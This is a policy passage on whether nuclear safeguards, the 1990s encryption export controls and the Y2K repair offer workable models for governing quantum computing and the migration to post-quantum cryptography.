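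In Kop's version, states would renounce certain high-risk quantum capabilities and keep the right to peaceful research. Those that complied would get help with non-sensitive technology. A new agency would collect declarations from governments, inspect laboratories and report to the treaty's members and the United Nations. AI researchers have borrowed this model, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews such work, including what will not carry over to AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the model is attractive because the treaty sets the commitments and an independent agency has the technical means to verify them.

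The IAEA's system works much like a bank audit:

1. A state declares all its nuclear material and where it is.
2. Each plant measures what comes in and what goes out, and regularly stops to measure everything it holds.
3. Inspectors check the records and measure samples themselves, mainly by detecting the radiation that plutonium and uranium give off.
4. Between visits, cameras and tamper-proof seals show whether anybody has moved anything.
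5. The inspectors compare any shortfall with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that is nearly ready for use in a weapon, the goal is to notice a loss within a month.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480. It should have 220 left. If inspectors find only 211, then 9 kilograms are missing, enough for a bomb. But measurements have errors, and at a large plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. At such plants, cameras, seals and frequent checks matter as much as the accounting.

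Nuclear safeguards are possible because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, making either takes a large plant, and the material does not vanish. An inspector who can account for all of it knows that none has gone into a weapon.

Quantum computers contain no material that inspectors could track the way they track plutonium. Helium-3 comes closest, but trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines do not need it, and laboratories also use helium-3 refrigerators for basic physics. Tracking the atoms in neutral-atom machines would be impractical because the quantities are so small. If Cain's smallest codebreaking design used rubidium, its qubits would weigh about a billionth of a billionth of a gram, and one gram of the metal would supply more atoms than all the world's laboratories could use. Counting qubits would not work either, because an operator can make new ones or switch some off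 before inspectors arrive.

Inspectors could run test programs instead of counting. Passing a hard test would show that a machine is capable, but failing would not show that it isn't, because the owner may have added noise or disabled some of the qubits. DARPA's tests make sense because an operator who wants to sell a machine has every reason to show its full ability, while a government hiding a codebreaking machine would make it perform worse than it can.

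Breaking a key also leaves no trace on a quantum computer, which remains physically identical to one that has simulated a catalyst. Enriching uranium, by contrast, scatters tiny particles that inspectors can collect with a cotton swab, and seismometers on other continents can detect a bomb test.

Kop accepts much of this. He writes that algorithms and software are far harder to define and verify than nuclear material, and that states would resist inspections of their laboratories. He proposes starting with a few specific high-risk capabilities, voluntary codes and measures that build trust.

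The strongest reply on his side comes from the IAEA's own history. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors were checking the material it had declared. From 1997, the agency asked states to accept wider checks, including declarations about the manufacture of centrifuge parts, so modern safeguards track equipment as well as material. Few companies make the largest refrigerators or the most precise lasers used in quantum computers, and an agency could ask them to declare their large orders. This would miss states that make their own equipment, and China already makes refrigerators, but it would be better than having no checks.

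Governments have a weaker motive to accept intrusive inspections than they had when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968. Any country can replace its encryption, whereas none could protect its cities from nuclear weapons. *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (2025) therefore recommends urgent migration to quantum-resistant encryption rather than slowing quantum computing, which would also slow every benign use. A country that has migrated has much less to fear from a rival's quantum computer, though the rival could still decrypt messages it had already recorded. The parties to a treaty would also have to agree on who may own a codebreaking quantum computer. The 1968 treaty accepted the weapons that five states already had, but no state is known to have a codebreaking quantum computer, and the intelligence agencies of the leading countries presumably want one.

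The IAEA model is therefore a poor fit, but two other parts of the nuclear system could transfer. One is the exchange of access for commitments. Countries without a quantum programme could get reserved computing time if they accept rules on its use, and the provider could enforce the rules without inspectors. The other is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries have agreed since the 1970s what they will sell and on what conditions. Western governments already have nearly identical export lists for quantum technology, but they lack a regular meeting of this kind to agree on what the lists mean. The group makes decisions by consensus and includes Russia and China, so a quantum version would probably have to start with fewer members.

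### How the encryption controls of the 1990s failed

Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it. In practice, they could export mass-market software only with short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez found one by trying possible values on idle computers for eight days. American customers could get 128-bit keys, which would have taken the same computers 2^88 times as long to search.

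Officials struggled to control encryption mainly because it is only text. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP, an encryption program for email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Investigators spent three years examining whether he had exported a munition, and dropped the case in January 1996. His supporters published the program's source code as printed books, which the rules did not restrict, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

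Daniel Bernstein, who had wanted to publish his own encryption method as a graduate student, sued the government. Courts agreed with him in 1996 and 1999 that source code is a form of speech, and the government relaxed its rules before the case reached a final ruling. Bernstein later designed the curve behind X25519, the elliptic-curve method that protects much of the web today.

The Clinton administration also tried to make encryption that only the government could open. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for secure telephones. It worked as follows:

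1. Every chip had its own permanent key. The government kept a copy in two halves, one at NIST and the other at the Treasury.
2. When two people made a call, the phones agreed on a temporary key and encrypted the conversation with it.
3. The chip also sent a short data field containing its serial number and the temporary key, which it had encrypted with the permanent one.
4. Police with a warrant could record the call, read the serial number with special equipment, collect the two halves of the permanent key, and so recover the temporary one.

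In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way round the Clipper chip's key escrow. The receiving chip needed a valid law enforcement access field to work, but checked it with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make a strongly encrypted call that the police could not decrypt. Few people, especially abroad, wanted a phone to which the government held the key. Hardly anyone outside the government bought one, and by 1996 the plan had been abandoned.

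In January 2000 the US government let companies export ordinary software with encryption keys of any length after a technical review. The old limits were still making Americans less safe in 2015. Researchers found that year that about 8% of the million most popular websites accepted the 512-bit Diffie–Hellman keys the old rules had allowed, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

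*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that AI resembles cryptography in being immaterial, running on general-purpose hardware and protecting as well as harming, and suggests that similar control measures might be the default for AI. The comparison fits quantum attack circuits but not quantum computers themselves. An attack circuit is text and can be published in a book, as PGP's code was. Google's secrecy about its circuits protected the method for only two months. Export rules on published circuits would do no better, and in the United States they might not survive a challenge in court. A quantum computer is a physical machine, which can't be spread by publishing it. Much of the skill of making good qubits is also unwritten, because engineers learn it by building chips and finding out why they fail, so controls on know-how inside companies can last longer than controls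 on code.

Defenders of the 1990s policy can argue that it worked for a while. Determined people could get PGP, but most people abroad used the encryption that came with their browser, which for several years was weak enough for an intelligence agency to read. The policy could delay the spread of strong encryption because a couple of American companies made nearly all the browsers. Quantum computing is similarly concentrated, so requiring cloud providers to check their customers could stop a casual criminal for years.

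Earlier encryption controls also did harm by weakening everyone's defences to preserve the government's ability to attack. Post-quantum encryption is the defence against quantum computers, and officials have so far encouraged its spread. The worst mistake they could repeat would be to restrict exports of strong post-quantum methods or ask for a backdoor.

### The year-2000 repair

The year-2000 problem was unusual because people knew both the fault and the deadline. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so in 2000 a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. Marchant and colleagues compare replacing current encryption to fixing the year-2000 problem, because in both cases organisations run complex systems from many suppliers, have to find out where those systems rely on something unsafe, and are unsure what laws and contracts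 require them to do.

Some features of the American Y2K repair would be worth copying. In 1998 President Clinton appointed a single official, John Koskinen, to coordinate it. Agencies reported their progress every quarter, and a congressional subcommittee published a grade for each one. A law passed that October protected companies from some lawsuits if they shared information about their repairs. Agencies' inventories of vulnerable encryption are secret today, for good reason, but Congress could still publish a grade for each agency without naming any system. Legal protection for suppliers who admit that a product contains old encryption would also speed up the search.

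The federal government spent more than $8 billion on Year 2000 computer repairs, or around $16 billion at today's prices. That figure includes the Pentagon, while the official estimate of $7.1 billion for post-quantum migration leaves out national security systems, so the two are only roughly comparable. Still, replacing encryption is at least as complicated as correcting dates, which is a reason to suspect the estimate is too low.

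The Y2K bug caused no widespread failures in January 2000, though a computer in Sheffield got the ages of about 150 pregnant women wrong and so miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome in their pregnancies. Many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger, pointing out that some countries had spent much less on preparation and also had few problems. If the post-quantum migration succeeds, officials will face the same complaint, since nobody will be able to see the thefts it prevented.

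Moving to post-quantum encryption differs from fixing the Year 2000 bug most in its deadline. Nobody knows when a codebreaking quantum computer will arrive, and eavesdroppers can do harm years earlier by recording messages to decrypt later. In 1999 a technician could test a program by setting the computer's clock forward, but nobody can test post-quantum encryption against a machine that does not exist. Date faults also usually produced obvious errors, while an organisation that migrates too late may never learn that somebody has read its messages.

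The repair of the Year 2000 bug was mostly permanent, because a year stored as four digits stays correct. Some programmers took a shortcut and made their programs read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and a few of those programs failed in January 2020. Encryption, however, may need replacing again, because mathematicians could find a weakness in the new methods.

Defenders of the comparison with Y2K can answer that governments have supplied the missing deadline. A manager in a federal agency has a date, 31 December 2030, set by presidential order, and the work looks much as it did in 1998. This is the best reason to set legal deadlines, but unlike 1 January 2000, they can be postponed. A president can change an order, and the EU postponed its AI rules six days before they were due to take effect.
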